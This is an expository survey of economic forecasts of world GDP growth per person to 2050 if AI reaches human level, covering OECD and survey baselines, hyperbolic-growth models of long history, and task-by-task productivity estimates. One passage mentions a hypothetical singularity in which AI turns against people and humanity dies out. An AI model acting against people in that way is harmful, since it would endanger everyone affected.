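# Forecasts of world GDP growth per person to 2050 if AI reaches human level

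## World growth per person, and where it is heading without human-level AI

World output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the middle of the twentieth century. If AI came to match people at most paid work, that rate would probably rise, but forecasters disagree widely about how much. Some economists expect a rate only slightly above today's. Others, whose models let machines take over both production and research, forecast growth of 30% a year or more before 2050. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because some forecasts cover the United States and others the world, and some measure total output and others output per person.

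### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians adjust it for price changes to get real GDP, then divide that by the population to get real GDP per capita. This is a crude measure of living standards, partly because it leaves out unpaid work, but long records and many forecasts of it are available. Gross world product is the GDP of all countries added together, so it can grow simply because there are more people.

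Adding up the output of countries with different currencies requires exchange rates. Market rates make poor countries' economies look smaller than they are, since a meal or a haircut costs less there. Economists often use purchasing power parity (PPP) rates instead, at which a given sum buys the same goods in each country. The choice of rates also affects measured world growth. Suppose poor countries grow by 4% a year and rich ones by 1.5%. If poor countries produce half of world output at PPP but only 30% at market rates, the world grows by 2.75% a year at PPP and 2.25% at market rates.

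Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the work that employers pay people for, as well and as cheaply as people do. Definitions vary, and some differences, such as whether the work includes physical labour, matter a great deal for output. A conditional forecast gives growth on the assumption that such AI exists. An unconditional forecast averages growth with and without it, weighted by the probability of each. The baseline is the path a forecaster expects without human-level AI, and a claim that AI will raise growth means that growth will be higher than this baseline.

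### Taking out population growth

If output grows at rate *g* and population at rate *n*, output per person grows at (1 + *g*)/(1 + *n*) − 1, which is close to *g* − *n* when the rates are small. World output now grows by about 2.9% a year and population by a little over 0.8%, so output per person grows by roughly 2% a year.

Most forecasters take *n* from the United Nations. In July 2024 the United Nations (2024) put world population at 8.2 billion and expected it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. That edition was still the UN Population Division's flagship report in October 2026. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports its population growth rates as 0.83% for 2026 and 0.5% for 2046. Voronoi's *Projected Population Change by Country (2025-2050)* (2026) gives an increase of about 1.4 billion people between 2025 and 2050, nearly all of it in sub-Saharan Africa on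 net, which would bring the world total to about 9.6 billion.

The UN has lowered these projections more than once. Its 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. The 2022 edition was the first to put the peak within this century, at about 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved it to 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). In August 2026 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projected a much lower and earlier peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

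In *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050*, a Center for Global Development paper, Kenny and Gehan (2023) reran their forecast with a smaller population. They replaced the UN's medium projection at the time, 9.7 billion people in 2050, with its low projection of 8.9 billion. This raised world income per person in 2050 by about 7%, equivalent to an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Fewer births raise income per person at first because they reduce the population long before they reduce the number of workers.

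Population adds some uncertainty to a baseline forecast of growth per person, but not much. It hardly matters for the fastest AI forecasts. If gross world product grew by 30% a year and population grew by 0.5%, output per person would grow by 29.4%.

### What compounding does by 2050

Growth compounds, so a constant annual rate *r* multiplies income by (1 + *r*)^24 over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050. The last column below starts from $16,000 a year, about the world average for 2019 by Kenny and Gehan's measure, at PPP and in 2017 prices.

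| Growth per year | Income in 2050 as a multiple of 2026 | Years to double | $16,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 1.35 | 56 | $21,600 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 35 | $25,700 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 14 | $51,600 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 7.3 | $158,000 |
| 18% | 53 | 4.2 | $850,000 |
| 30% | 540 | 2.6 | $8.7 million |

Explosive growth means growth in gross world product of 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. As the table shows, this is far above even the high end of ordinary growth. Growth of 5% a year would be remarkable for the whole world, but it would give the average person in 2050 an income that many people in rich countries already have.

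A growth rate *in* 2050 is also very different from an average rate *until* 2050. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 19 years and then by 30% a year for five ends up 5.4 times as rich, an average growth rate of 7.3% a year. The result depends heavily on when the fast years begin, so a forecast of only the final rate is of little use for estimating income in 2050.

### The record since 1800

The British economic historian Angus Maddison compiled the longest series of world income, which researchers continue as the Maddison Project. Average income grew at a rate close to zero before 1800, though the estimates for those centuries are rough. Some forecasters still read them as evidence that growth has been speeding up all along. The Maddison figures put world GDP per person at roughly $1,100 in 1820, $3,400 in 1950 and $15,000 in 2018, in 2011 prices. Growth therefore averaged about 0.9%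 a year from 1820 to 1950 and a little over 2% from 1950 to 2018.

Modern national accounts show similar growth. In *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, Liu and McKibbin (2025) calculate from World Bank data that world GDP per capita has tripled since 1960 at market exchange rates. That is about 1.7% a year. Income per person rose almost tenfold in upper-middle-income countries and fourfold in high-income ones, but hardly moved in low-income countries. A large part of the world's 2% growth has come from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which a country can do only once.

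The pandemic cut world output per person by roughly 4% in 2020. Output per person then rose by more than 5% in 2021 as economies reopened, the fastest rate in about half a century, but the net gain over the two years was only about 1%. The rebound had nothing to do with AI, and it came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Growth measured from 2020 is inflated by this recovery. To avoid the problem, Kenny and Gehan use 2019 figures in place of those for 2020, while Liu and McKibbin compare their projections with the average for 2000 to 2019.

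### How forecasters build a baseline

Most long-run projections start from a production function, an equation that turns labour and capital into output. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes one of the best-documented versions, and Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, describes its latest update. In a common notation the equation is

*Y* = (*E* × *L*)^0.67 × *K*^0.33

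where *Y* is output, *L* the number of people at work, *K* the stock of capital (machines, buildings, dwellings) and *E* the efficiency of labour. The exponent 0.67 is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Guillemette uses the same value for every country, although measured shares differ; in the United States the share is roughly 55 to 60%, depending on the measure.

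This form, called Cobb-Douglas, fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 1. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the scarcer input limits output. At 1, adding capital always raises output, but by less and less. Ten per cent more capital per worker raises output per worker by only about 3%. Investment alone therefore cannot keep income growing, and in the long run output per worker rises only as fast as *E*. Many other studies describe the same progress as growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In this equation, efficiency growth of 1% a year equals total factor productivity growth of about 0.67%.

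To project employment, Guillemette takes the UN's medium population figures for ages 15 to 74 and follows each generation's employment rate forward, allowing for factors such as rising employment among women and retirement ages that governments have already legislated. Investment adjusts slowly so that the capital stock approaches 3.4 times yearly output, a historical average for advanced countries. Education enters the equation only through employment rates and, indirectly, through *E*. Other forecasters include it explicitly, usually by multiplying labour by an index of average years of schooling.

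That leaves efficiency, which carries most of the forecast. Its growth in each country has several parts:

- Global technical progress adds 1% a year everywhere.
- Countries behind the United States close some of the gap each year. A country with average institutions, openness and inflation closes about 1.3% of it, at which speed half the gap takes more than fifty years to disappear. For sub-Saharan Africa the speed is about 0.7%.
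- Global warming subtracts a little, and more as temperatures rise.
- A "momentum" term carries forward whatever recent growth the other parts do not explain, and loses half its size about every six years.

World GDP per person is forecast to grow by an average of 1.3% a year to 2050. Technical progress adds 1 percentage point a year and catching up adds 0.6, while climate damage subtracts 0.1 and momentum subtracts 0.2.

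World potential output, which is output with the business cycle taken out, is growing by 2.9% a year now, and its growth is projected to slow to 2.7% in the early 2030s and 2.1% in the early 2040s. Growth per person falls from about 2% to 1¼% by 2050, at PPP. If the decline is even, average income in 2050 will be a little less than 1.5 times its 2026 level. Most of the fall in total growth comes from slower growth in the number of people of working age. This has much less effect on growth per person, because changes in the share of people who are of working age barely affect it at the world level. Guillemette (2025), in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off*, explains that growth also slows because emerging economies get closer to the frontier and have less left to copy.

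The most important assumption for AI forecasts is the 1% rate of technical progress, which Guillemette bases on the average for large advanced economies over about thirty years. Before 2019 the OECD used 1.5%, but it lowered the figure because productivity growth had been disappointing. *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities* (Cormann, 2025) puts current potential growth per person in the OECD countries at 1.4%, down from about 2.2% in the late 1990s. A forecaster who expects human-level AI could accept the assumptions about demography and the speed at which India catches up, but doubt that a rate taken from thirty years without such AI is relevant to the next twenty-four. Guillemette asks readers to treat the scenarios as illustrations of long-run challenges, not as predictions.

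### How far baselines differ

Liu and McKibbin collected projections from finance ministries, banks, international organisations and universities. Across these studies, average growth in world GDP per capita from 2025 to 2050 ranges from 1.04% to 2.72% a year, with a mean of 1.87%. Part of the spread arises because some studies weight countries using market exchange rates and others use purchasing power parity (PPP). Most expect slower growth than in the past two decades, and most leave out AI because many forecasters chose their methods before language models became capable.

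Forecasts differ little for rich countries, with annual growth per person in advanced economies as a group ranging from 0.90% to 1.70%. The ranges are much wider for India (1.42% to 7.04%), China (1.41% to 6.08%) and Africa (0.68% to 5.2%). Indian income per person rises by 44% over the period in one study and by 486% in another. The uncertainty in a world baseline is therefore mostly about how fast poorer countries catch up, and only slightly about how fast the frontier moves. In AI forecasts, the uncertainty is mostly about the frontier.

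Their own projection shows how much growth depends on whether other regions catch up with US productivity. They use G-Cubed, a model with 18 regions and six sectors in each, linked through trade and capital flows. They assume that US labour productivity grows by 1.4% a year and that only some developing Asian economies gain on it, because the other regions have not been gaining in recent decades. As a result, their world figure is near the bottom of the survey. Income per person grows by 2.69% a year in China, 2.66% in India, 1.47% in sub-Saharan Africa and 1.14% in Western Europe. Ageing slows growth considerably in some places. Japan grows by 1.05% a year with the ageing that the UN projects, but would grow by 2.10% if its population kept its 2024 size and age structure.

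Liu and McKibbin also run an illustrative scenario with AI. Productivity growth in the United States rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year until it reaches 2.0% in 2030, then stays there to 2050. Every other region gets the same boost. US income per person then grows by an average of 1.80% a year instead of 1.38%, and in most regions the gain offsets the effect of ageing. But the United States has averaged a rate of 2% over the past 150 years, so AI in this scenario restores the old trend.

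Kenny and Gehan use 844 observations of past decades to examine which features of a country at the start of a decade were associated with its growth over the next ten years. Their equation includes five: income, the share of people under 15, the share over 65, average years of schooling, and average temperature above 13°C. Schooling is associated with faster growth and the other four with slower growth. They avoid a production function because, they argue, assumptions about capital and technology include unstated assumptions about future policy.

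Kenny and Gehan's coefficients imply growth of about 1.1% a year for a country with an income of $60,000, 18% of its people under 15, 17% over 65, 13 years of schooling and an average temperature of 14°C. They imply about 2.5% for a country with an income of $3,000, 40% of its people under 15, 3% over 65, six years of schooling and an average temperature of 25°C. Kenny and Gehan use the results for 2030 to calculate those for 2040, which they then use to calculate those for 2050.

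In this forecast, world income per person grows 1.4% a year, from about $16,000 to about $25,000 in 2050. It stays at $16,000 in the low case and reaches $39,000 in the high case, which is growth of 3.0% a year. These cases give every country the same moderately bad or moderately good luck in all three decades. The estimated chance of luck that good three decades in a row is about 3% for a single country, so the bounds are very wide for the whole world.

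The central figure is also uncertain. The equation explains only 13% of the variation in past growth. Kenny and Gehan's forecast of world income in 2050 falls to about $22,400 when they add a time trend, and rises to about $30,100 when they let each country keep its own historical tendency to grow fast or slowly. The yearly growth rate therefore ranges from 1.1% to 2.1% under the same scenario. They tried several versions before choosing one, and concede that this amounts to "a fishing expedition".

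| Baseline | Growth of world GDP per capita, per year | Range | Multiple of income over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillemette, OECD | about 2% now, 1¼% by 2050 | one path | about 1.5 |
| Liu and McKibbin, survey | 1.87% on average | 1.04% to 2.72% | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.9) |
| Kenny and Gehan | about 1.4% on average | 0% to 3.0% | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) |

Long-term forecasts have a poor record. Kenny and Gehan look back at two scenarios that the oil company Shell drew up in 1992. In the more pessimistic one, income per person in the OECD countries roughly doubled between 1990 and 2020, but it actually rose by only 45%. Poorer countries did better than that scenario projected. Even over five years, the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts have errors about 84% as large as those from assuming that recent growth will continue. The baselines suggest growth of roughly 1¼% to 2% a year, and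 none comes close to 5%, though bad luck could push growth well below that range.

### Level effects, growth effects and a singularity

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plots US GDP per capita from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 along several paths. The chart helps clarify what people mean when they say that AI will raise growth. Its growth rates do not carry over to the world, because it covers only the US, the country at the frontier.

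The orange line extends the past trend. US income per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Depression, electrification and the computer. If AI is another technology like electrification or the computer, growth stays at 1.9% and income in 2050 is about 1.6 times its 2024 level. On this view, AI may matter a great deal without raising the growth rate, because the past trend already includes the effects of inventions that large.

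For the green line, Wynne and Derr add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, the low end of a range from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, and then return growth to 1.9%. Ten years at 2.2% instead of 1.9% leave income 3% higher. Starting from about $70,000, that comes to some $3,400 a year by 2050, consistent with Wynne and Derr's "a few thousand dollars". This is a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. Until the ten years end, it looks the same as a lasting rise in growth.

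A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. If the same 0.3-point boost were permanent, US income would be 8% above the old trend in 2050 and 25% above it in 2100, while the green line would still be 3% above it. At the top of the Goldman Sachs range, a temporary boost of 3 points a year for ten years leaves income about a third higher. That is a large gain by any historical standard, but it is still a level effect. A forecast of "3 points more growth" can mean either a temporary boost like this or a permanent one that keeps compounding.

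The red and purple lines represent a technological singularity, in which AI passes human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the other, they turn against people and humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and saw little evidence in 2025 for giving either much weight. The orange and green lines come from a simple calculation based on a measured trend and an assumed addition to it, while the red and purple lines were drawn without a rate, date or mechanism behind them.

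To compute a line like the red one, a forecaster would need a rule for how the growth rate rises from year to year. Economists call growth accelerating, or superexponential, when its rate keeps rising, so a steady 30% a year does not qualify.

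## Projecting from the long history of accelerating growth

Over thousands of years, the world economy has grown faster as it has become larger, so a forecaster can fit a curve to output since antiquity and extend it forward. This is the oldest argument for a steep rise in growth after 2020. It doesn't depend on any assumption about AI, and in some versions projected output becomes infinite before 2050.

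### A growth rate that rises with output

Suppose that output *Y* changes over time according to

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*. If *b* is 0, the growth rate is always *a* and growth is exponential. If *b* is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy expands. The growth rate doubles when output doubles if *b* = 1, and when output quadruples if *b* = 0.5.

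Collecting the terms in *Y* on one side and integrating gives

*Y*^(−*b*) = *Y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*

where *Y*₀ is output at the start. The right-hand side falls in a straight line. When it reaches zero, *Y* is infinite, and this happens after 1/(*b* × *g*₀) years, where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

Take *b* = 0.5 and growth of 3% a year. Infinity is then 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years, away. The growth rate doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed:

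| Years from the start | Growth per year | Output as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 |
| 58 | 24% | 64 |
| 62.5 | 48% | 256 |
| 67 | infinite | infinite |

Steady growth of 3% a year would multiply output by less than 6 in the first 58 years. But steady and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart for the first couple of decades, which makes the theory difficult to test on recent data.

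### More people, more ideas

The usual reason for expecting *b* to be positive is that an idea takes the same effort to discover however many people use it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, builds a model on this with three assumptions. First, output depends on technology and on the number of people working a fixed amount of land, so each extra person adds less output than the last. Second, population rises until income per person returns to a fixed, low level, as Thomas Malthus argued. Third, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population.

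If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. A larger population then improves technology faster. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is the equation above with *b* = 1.

Kremer's data fit this loosely until the 1960s. World population was about 170 million in the year 1, growing by 0.06% a year. It was 1.6 billion in 1900, growing by 0.8%, and 3 billion in 1960, growing by 2%. If growth had stayed proportional to population, it would have been about 3% a year in the 1980s, but it was 1.8%. Kremer also compares societies that had no contact with each other's technology, and finds that those that started with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the shape of one curve.

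Output per person stays constant in the simple version of this model because population grows as fast as output. In Kremer's fuller version, income per person rises gradually, and families eventually have fewer children as they get richer.

### Adding chance to the curve

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits the curve to total output instead of population. The series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 prices) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Until 1820, nearly all the growth was in population, and output per person rose only to about $710.

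Earlier researchers mostly fitted a curve to the data and treated deviations from it as noise. Roodman borrows from the mathematics of financial options and includes random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a war changes the size of the economy and hence its later growth. Roughly, the growth rate is *aY*^*b*, minus a small allowance for depreciation, plus a random shock. The best fit to the historical record gives *b* = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

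Starting from 2019, the model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives a median date of 2047 for infinite world output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the chance of avoiding it came out at about 1 in 10^69. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the same model gives even odds that growth of world output reaches 30% a year by 2043, or a little over 29% per person.

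Without the random shocks, the curve reaches a world output of about $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Given UN population projections, that is roughly $56,000 per person in 2037 and $3.2 million in 2046, compared with $9,700 in 2019. Output per person grows by an average of about 10% a year up to 2037 and by more than 50% a year afterwards.

Roodman also fits the model directly to output per person. The median date is then 2028 for the world and 2065 for France, which stands in for the leading economies. Neither date deserves much weight, because an economy reinvests its total output rather than its output per person, and because a typical simulated path in both fits reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

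### Steps instead of a curve

The record may also consist of a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. The economist Robin Hanson describes two million years of output this way in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and under industry it eventually doubles every 6.3 years. A faster period might need an economy of a certain size or density before it can start, which would explain why it did not start sooner.

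Hanson then assumes that the next jump in the growth rate will resemble earlier ones, including the jump from the growth of animal brains to that of human hunting societies. This gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version, the sum of four exponential curves, gives a doubling time between about 18 days and four years. Doubling every four years is growth of 19% a year, or about 18% per person. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow more than a millionfold in a year, and population growth would make almost no difference to growth per person.

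The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, it would end in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 in the simpler version, depending on which earlier mode is used. The preferred version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson's estimates of the speed also changed considerably. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online message from June 1998 (Hanson 1998), gave a doubling time between one month and four years, and a later version of Hanson's paper mentions doubling times of days. This is not surprising, since the estimates rest on only three or four earlier growth modes. The idea that growth could jump again seems much better supported than any particular doubling time.

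### Forecasts that have come due

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population. Apparently as a joke, they said it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and the population was about 8.3 billion on the predicted date. The hyperbola that best fitted Hanson's data on world output reached infinity in 2004.

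Hanson's growth modes have a mixed record. Using only data up to 1900, the simpler version implies that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred version implies only 22-fold growth. Hanson chose both forms when the century was nearly over, so neither result was a true forecast. The preferred version also has industry overtaking the older mode in 2020, which implies total growth of about 5.5% a year then and more later, but actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%.

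In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that better computers help engineers design better ones while spending on computing also rises, so the growth rate of computing power itself grows exponentially. Unlike hyperbolic growth, this path never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain by about 2023 and that of all human brains by about 2049.

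The January 2001 version of the essay also forecast that US output could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, or roughly 2.8% per person with population growing by about 0.7%. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), by the US think tank FAI, finds that total growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil later argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services and cheaper computing. Even if he is right, that does not make the forecast accurate, because it was about GDP. His argument also gives a reason to expect that some benefits of human-level AI would never appear in measured growth.

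### Why growth stopped accelerating

Tom Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that also employed Roodman. The report offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and its end. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again.

A simplified example from Roodman shows why such a loop speeds up. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If the economy invests at the same rate, each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output in the next generation is 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase after the fourfold increase in the first generation.

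The loop broke around 1880, when people in the leading economies began having fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. More output still led to more capital and better technology, but Davidson argues that this was not enough to keep growth accelerating. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year. The number of researchers rose, but each further improvement in technology took more research, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

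Human-level AI could restore the loop because an economy can use its extra output to build more AI systems, much as it once used it to feed more people. Those systems would produce more ideas, which would raise output further. Whether growth would accelerate depends on how well these systems can replace people and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

The restored loop would raise GDP per person much more than the old one did. In the old loop, extra output supported a larger population, so income per person hardly rose. AI systems do work but do not count as population, so nearly all of the acceleration would show up as growth per person.

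Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and considers stagnation highly plausible too. If AI does not arrive, slower population growth means fewer new researchers and slower growth in output per person. His colleague Ajeya Cotra put the probability of AI that drives world output growth to 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson found no good economic reason to dismiss those figures, though this falls short of endorsing them.

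### How much the date depends on the data

The ancient figures are poor. One set of error margins that Roodman uses is ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on the same population estimates for most of the period before 1900, so their results do not independently show that growth accelerated. Early incomes are even less certain. DeLong (1998), whose output series Hanson used, inferred them from population growth. Roodman rejects that method because it relies on a relationship from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when population no longer held incomes near subsistence.

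Yet errors in the ancient data barely move Roodman's date. Scaling every observation down or up by its error margin gives 2050 or 2043. How he treats the years after 1950 matters much more:

| Data in Roodman's fit | *b* | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
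| From 10,000 BCE, one figure a decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman prefers the sparser data because yearly figures include short-term swings that could bias *b* downwards. The argument is reasonable, but using the sparser data makes the projection reach infinity about 20 or more years earlier.

The larger problem is that growth since 1960 has been slower and steadier than the curve implies. Roodman's preferred values imply growth of about 7% in 2019, more than twice the actual 2.9%. With growth at 2.9% and *b* = 0.55, the curve reaches infinity in 63 years, and that point stays 63 years away for as long as growth stays at 2.9%. A curve that starts from 2.9% in 2026 gives growth of a little under 5% in 2050, or a little over 4% per person. Growth per person averages about 3% a year from 2026 to 2050, the same as in Kenny and Gehan's high case without AI.

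Some recent evidence points against acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages, so its growth rate falls as its level rises (*b* = −1 for productivity in the notation above).

Defenders of the long view reply that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. Standard models produce it because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. If technology and population both respond to output, as they surely do over thousands of years, growth almost never settles at a constant rate. Davidson adds that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise in the growth rate. He gives the recent trend more weight for the near future and the long record more weight for later. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

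Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that it omits something that eventually matters, such as natural resources or the time people need to adopt inventions. When he adds resources that growth uses up, output takes off and then collapses. He reads the curve as evidence that the world economy is unstable, perhaps in either direction. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, he concedes that with such bad data, elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. He still defends a formal model of the errors, because without one almost any curve can be said to fit the data.

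None of these replies adds AI to the growth curve. Roodman considers AI the most likely cause of another explosion, but his equation's only variable is total output, so the date it gives doesn't take progress in AI into account. That date is even less useful if, as Davidson suggests, the loop broke around 1880. Growth would then start accelerating again only when machines can replace the missing people, and output figures since antiquity can't be used to predict when that will happen.

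## Adding up savings task by task

The lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from what AI already does in particular jobs. An economist estimates how much AI saves on a task and the share of the economy made up of such tasks, then multiplies the two. The results range from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Nearly all cover about ten years in the United States or other rich countries. Since AI does not change the population in these calculations, an extra point of GDP growth is also an extra point of growth per person.

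### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how a saving in one part of the economy affects the whole. If one part becomes cheaper to run, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that part's share of the economy times its cost saving:

TFP gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%. That frees 0.2% of the economy's resources to produce something else, with no less bookkeeping done. The total saving across the economy is the sum of the savings in each industry.

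The rule holds if markets are competitive, so that prices reflect costs, and if the changes are small. Both are reasonable assumptions for a modest saving on bookkeeping.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), a paper that first appeared in 2024. The calculation is for the United States over ten years and has four inputs:

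- About 20% of work, weighted by its share of GDP, is exposed to AI. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks by how much of each one a language model could do.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks. Svanberg and colleagues estimated this figure for computer vision, at the prices of the time.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of two experiments, one with a 40% gain in professional writing and one with a 14% gain in customer service.
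- Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so a saving on labour reduces the total cost by less.

The first two inputs give the share of the economy that AI affects, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%. The other two give the average cost saving, 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. A revised version lowered this to about 0.06 points a year.

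GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when capital becomes more productive. Acemoglu puts the rise in GDP at 1.1%, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, a news report from June 2024.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.7% may be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge, such as writing a short text. Much other work depends on context and has no clear measure of success, so AI will probably save less on it. Allowing for this reduces the gain to 0.53%.

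### Other inputs, other results

Soon after Acemoglu's paper appeared, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a gain almost ten times as large. They changed three of the four inputs:

| Change | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Raise exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% |
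| Raise the profitable share | 60% | 50% | 27% | 4.6% |
| Raise the labour saving | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

The result is 0.68 points of TFP growth a year for advanced economies. The 60% comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. The profitable share rises to 50% because computing has been getting about 22% cheaper each year, so AI that costs too much today may be profitable in ten years. The 40% saving includes an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was too narrow.

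The profitability argument seems the strongest of the three. The share of tasks that are profitable to automate at one year's prices is a poor guide to the next decade when prices are falling this fast, and a share measured for computer vision may not apply to language models. Applying a 40% saving to 60% of the economy is harder to defend, because researchers ran the experiments on work that suited AI. Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year includes Acemoglu's estimate at the low end.

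*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) keeps the 23% but doubles exposure to 40%. Arnon, who works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gets the higher figure by reading the same data differently. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five groups, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, according to whether AI could do none of the work, less than 50%, 50–90%, 90–99% or all of it. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the scores for percentages of work, so he left out tasks scored 0.5 because they seemed only half automatable, although AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better.

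With 40% exposure and a labour saving of 25%, the formula gives a gain of about 1.3%. Arnon then assumes that the labour saving rises to 40% and the affected share of GDP rises from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades. With Acemoglu's labour share, these inputs give a gain of 3.4%. Arnon's own projection is that US TFP and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

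The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) calculates the savings industry by industry and puts the gain for the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth (growth in output per hour or per worker). It assumed a cost saving of 30% per task, according to Cunningham's comparison of forecasts, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). If the saving applies to the whole cost of a task, AI would have to affect roughly 8 to 20% of the economy to produce these gains, compared with 4.6% in Acemoglu's calculation.

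In the OECD model, cheaper banking or software also lowers costs for the industries that buy it, which adds to the gain. The model includes an opposing effect that economists call Baumol's growth disease. When a service gets cheaper, customers may spend less on it in total, so industries with little productivity growth make up more of the economy, which reduces the gain.

The OECD's estimates have since risen. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a 2025 policy brief by the OECD team, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year for the United States and the United Kingdom, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI. It gives 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan, which have fewer industries such as finance and adopt AI more slowly. The abstract of a still later version of *Miracle or Myth*, quoted on a Japanese economics blog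 (himaginary, 2025, *奇跡か伝説か*), gives 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth.
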